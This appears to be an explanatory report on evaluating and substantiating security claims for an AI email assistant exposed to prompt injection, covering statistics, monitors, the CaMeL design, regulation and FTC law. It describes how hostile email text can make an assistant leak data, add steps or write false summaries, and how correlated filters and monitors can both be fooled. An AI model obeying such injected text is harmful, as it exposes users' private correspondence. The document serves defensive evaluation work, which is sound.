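| Monitoring: staff get an alert about suspicious mail and unusual activity | A chance to catch attacks that the testers didn't think of | Attacks that the monitor can't recognise |
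| Incident record: no confirmed leak in six months | Evidence from ordinary use | Leaks that nobody noticed, or few serious attackers |

Only the test provides direct evidence about the figure of one in a hundred. With no successes on 300 independently chosen goals, the 95% upper bound is just under 1%. The test may take 15,000 emails. One success would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the maker would then have to test about 475 goals in total, with no further successes, to bring it back below 1%. If the 300 goals are really 30 goals in ten wordings each, the evidence is much weaker even with no successes.

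The address list is easier to verify, but it covers only messages. Data might also leave if the assistant loads a web page from a server the attacker runs. The monitor could catch that, though an alert after a leak comes too late for the first victim. The monitor is mainly useful because it lets staff block an attacker who keeps trying, which makes the limit of 50 emails more realistic.

The incident record is the weakest of the four, although customers may find it the most reassuring. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the case had treated it as paperwork and missed the danger. They had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

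The maker can multiply the failure rates of the filter and the monitor only if the two fail independently. If 2% of attacks get past the filter and 5% get past the monitor, independence would mean that 0.1% get past both. But if both use the same language model, the emails that fool one may also fool the other, and as many as 2% could get past both.

The maker should also list the events that require a review of the assurance case, such as a new model, a change to the filter, a new tool or a confirmed leak, and name the person who must then decide whether to withdraw the claim. Otherwise, the sales team may still be using the argument for version 4.1 when customers are running 4.2.

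### What evidence from design adds

Reviewers can check the address list by reading code. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that applies the same idea to a whole agent.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Anna's latest email. One language model, which receives the request but none of the mail, writes a short program to find Anna's email, extract the address, find the contract and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against security policies.

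Hostile text in the email can't add a step, such as a search for passwords, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. The text could still make the second model return the attacker's address. An earlier design by Willison, which also separated the two models, would then have sent the contract to that address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email rather than from the user, so a policy can stop the message or require the user's approval.

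The guarantee is that text the assistant reads can't change the plan, beyond any choices the plan leaves open, or send data where the policies forbid. It holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the policies are right, and the interpreter enforces them correctly. A user who pastes hostile text into the request therefore loses the protection. Debenedetti and colleagues leave formal verification of the interpreter to future work. They also acknowledge that private data can leak indirectly, for example if the number of times a program fetches a web page depends on a secret value.

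The guarantee doesn't cover what the assistant tells its user. A hostile email could still make the second model write a false summary, since doing so requires no forbidden tool call.

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as much text on a typical task, which makes the agent slower and more expensive.

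Customers who delegate open-ended work would probably lose more. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a to-do list, the right plan depends on text the planning model isn't allowed to see. Strict policies also produce more requests for approval, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all the requests they received.

If a maker accepts these drawbacks, design evidence means testers can look for bugs in the interpreter, gaps in the policies and ways for data to leak that the design doesn't cover. They no longer need thousands of emails to estimate how often hostile text adds a step to the plan. As Narisetty and colleagues warned, few people have yet tested such designs with attacks adapted to them.

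### US guidance

US guidance on these tests is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. It said in its notice (Federal Register, 2026) that the answers might inform guidelines and measurement methods.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies to NIST's request for information. Most of the large trade associations wanted guidance to stay voluntary, and one representing app developers warned against assuming that everyone has a giant cloud company's resources. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Others wanted a public database of AI flaws, like the CVE catalogue.

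Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. They were writing about reliability in general, but a similar target for security would take many trials to verify. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

CAISI has also drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until March 31, 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, an international network of government AI institutes published its own advice in Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It excludes red-teaming, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, which are the subjects a buyer of the email assistant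 most needs help with.

In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI recommends generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for estimating the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Researchers often use these statistical models to account for some questions being harder than others. When CAISI tried them on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the GLMMs often gave more precise estimates than current techniques. GLMMs could also suit security tests, in which a few very hard goals can distort an average.

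NIST's latest general framework is a draft from August 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". A buyer of the email assistant would learn more from an evaluation designed around it than from a generic one. But buyers can't compare scores if every maker designs its own evaluation.

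NIST is also testing models on data their developers haven't seen, which removes one reason to distrust the scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But the programme starts with models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet help someone choosing an email assistant.

### European law

The EU's AI Act is binding but leaves the test method and pass mark open. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk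 system must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

Most email assistants aren't high-risk systems. The category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, along with AI in certain regulated products. An assistant that ranked emailed job applications would probably qualify.

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were late.

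Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

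Developers can voluntarily use the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. They must explain to the Commission's AI Office why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, so the process resembles an assurance case more than a pass-or-fail test. The code concentrates on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and would rarely cover a leaked mailbox.

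An ordinary email assistant is more likely to fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software sold in the EU, but not most software that runs only as an online service. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From December 11, 2027, they must also test their products regularly and sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how the last requirement will apply to prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

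### What a certificate covers

A maker may also advertise a certificate showing that it meets a management standard. The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. ISO/IEC 27001 does much the same for information security. These certificates are some evidence that the maker will respond sensibly when someone reports a flaw. But neither standard sets a maximum attack success rate, so a certified company could sell an assistant that a simple prompt injection can compromise.

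AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 and requires outside adversarial testing at least every three months. The company also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to want accurate results. However, it has a commercial interest in certifying more customers.

### The White House accord

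The US government has preferred voluntary commitments from leading AI developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI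 companies should police themselves.

In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to dates. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

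The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards for them to check. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could both pass an audit while meeting very different requirements. And each company hires its own auditor, which raises doubts about the auditor's independence.

The accord's scope also limits how much it helps customers. Its controls cover dangerous capabilities, alignment and models that break into other systems. A favourable audit could increase confidence that a developer monitors its own agents, but it might not examine whether a stranger's email can make a customer's assistant leak information.

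### Advertised claims and the FTC

Consumer protection law applies more directly to a security claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires US advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. The FTC (1984) expects a company that advertises a level of support, such as "tests prove", to have at least that level. If the advertisement doesn't mention or imply any particular support, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts think reasonable.

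How these factors apply to attack success rates is largely untested. But a false claim about the email assistant could expose a customer's private correspondence, which favours a demanding standard. Expert opinion may also matter a lot. After Nasr and colleagues' results, a maker that ran only a few old AgentDojo attacks would struggle to find researchers who thought that was enough.

The rule also covers implied claims if the interpretation is reasonable. A maker that advertises "secure email, handled by AI" may therefore need evidence even if the small print describes the filter as best-effort.

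A company breaks the law if it has no reasonable basis for a claim when it makes it, even if later tests prove the claim true. The commission may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek. A company that advertises version 4.2 using tests of version 4.1 is therefore taking a legal risk, unless it has good reason to think the results also apply to version 4.2.

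The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about safety features. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. Two of the cases it cites are about car brakes, and it isn't clear that a filter for hostile email would count as a safety feature. The notice also makes it unlawful to misrepresent the level or type of support for any claim. Advertising a replay of old attacks as a test against determined hackers could break that rule.

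The FTC has already applied these principles to a security claim about AI. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security, had claimed that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim and for its claims that the software was highly accurate and free of bias. The commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case and accept a settlement, and the FTC made the order final the next month. IntelliVision may not make claims about detecting such tricks unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing". Each violation could cost it up to $51,744. The order doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so the company still has to match its claim to its evidence.

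*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the FTC began investigating the two companies in summer 2026 over possible consumer protection violations, and that a spokesperson later confirmed it had subpoenaed both. The FTC sent the subpoenas on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators can use these records to compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew at the time.

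*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26 and has made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A demand for documents or testimony is a way to gather evidence, not a finding that either company's claims are false. The inquiry began with safety incidents, and nothing made public so far shows that it concerns claims about prompt injection.

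A good audit under the White House accord might not protect a company from such a case. The commission's policy is to judge each case independently, even when a self-regulatory group has approved the claim. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies.

### What buyers can ask for

Buyers can use contracts to set requirements that standards and laws leave open. VentureBeat recommends that they ask for an attack success rate for each surface they will use, with and without safeguards, and treat a surface with no published rate as untested. It also recommends that they require tests by an adaptive attacker and by someone outside the vendor, and get written confirmation of which rate applies to the product they are buying.

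The settings need to match as well. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards applies when the model reasons at length before acting. With that mode off, no attack succeeded. A test of one safeguard may also provide little evidence about a finished product. Meta reports that its LlamaFirewall tools cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. A company that adds those tools to a different model and gives its agent access to real mailboxes can't assume it will get the same result.

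VentureBeat also advises buyers to run their own test before deployment and set a pass threshold. The attacks should fit the buyer's business. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, for which a success rate from requests unrelated to banking could be misleading. The threshold has to suit the size of the test. A buyer who sees no successes in 50 independent attacks can rule out a success rate above about 6%, but not one above 1%.

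The assurance case suggests other useful terms, such as notice before the maker changes the model or filter, access to logs, prompt incident reports and the right to retest. A large bank may be able to insist on all of these. A small firm that buys a standard subscription usually can't, so it depends more on published results and on limiting what the assistant can reach.

### Red-teaming as "security theater"

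In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined cases from industry, surveyed the research literature and found little agreement about what red-teaming is. Exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the testers attacked, who took part, what resources they had and which decisions the results affected. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater", the security researcher Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

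Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may be using it well in private. They mainly criticize public claims that cite a red-teaming exercise without describing it. Many red-teamers would agree. Microsoft's red team, for example, distinguishes its work from benchmarking.

Practice has improved since 2024. Some system cards now state the surface tested, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, and more testers use adaptive attackers. Results sometimes lead to changes in the product. For example, Apollo Research's tests led Anthropic to strengthen Claude Code's classifier, which is good evidence that the testing was not just for show.

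Test results are still only weakly linked to release decisions. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor on the coding test and released it anyway. That may have been reasonable, since a model can be better overall and safeguards can compensate for some weaknesses. But customers can't tell what result would have stopped the release. A maker could tell them by publishing a threshold before the test, such as a commitment not to release version 4.2 if attackers achieve more than 1% of their goals. The maker would then have a reason to hire weak attackers, so someone else should choose them.
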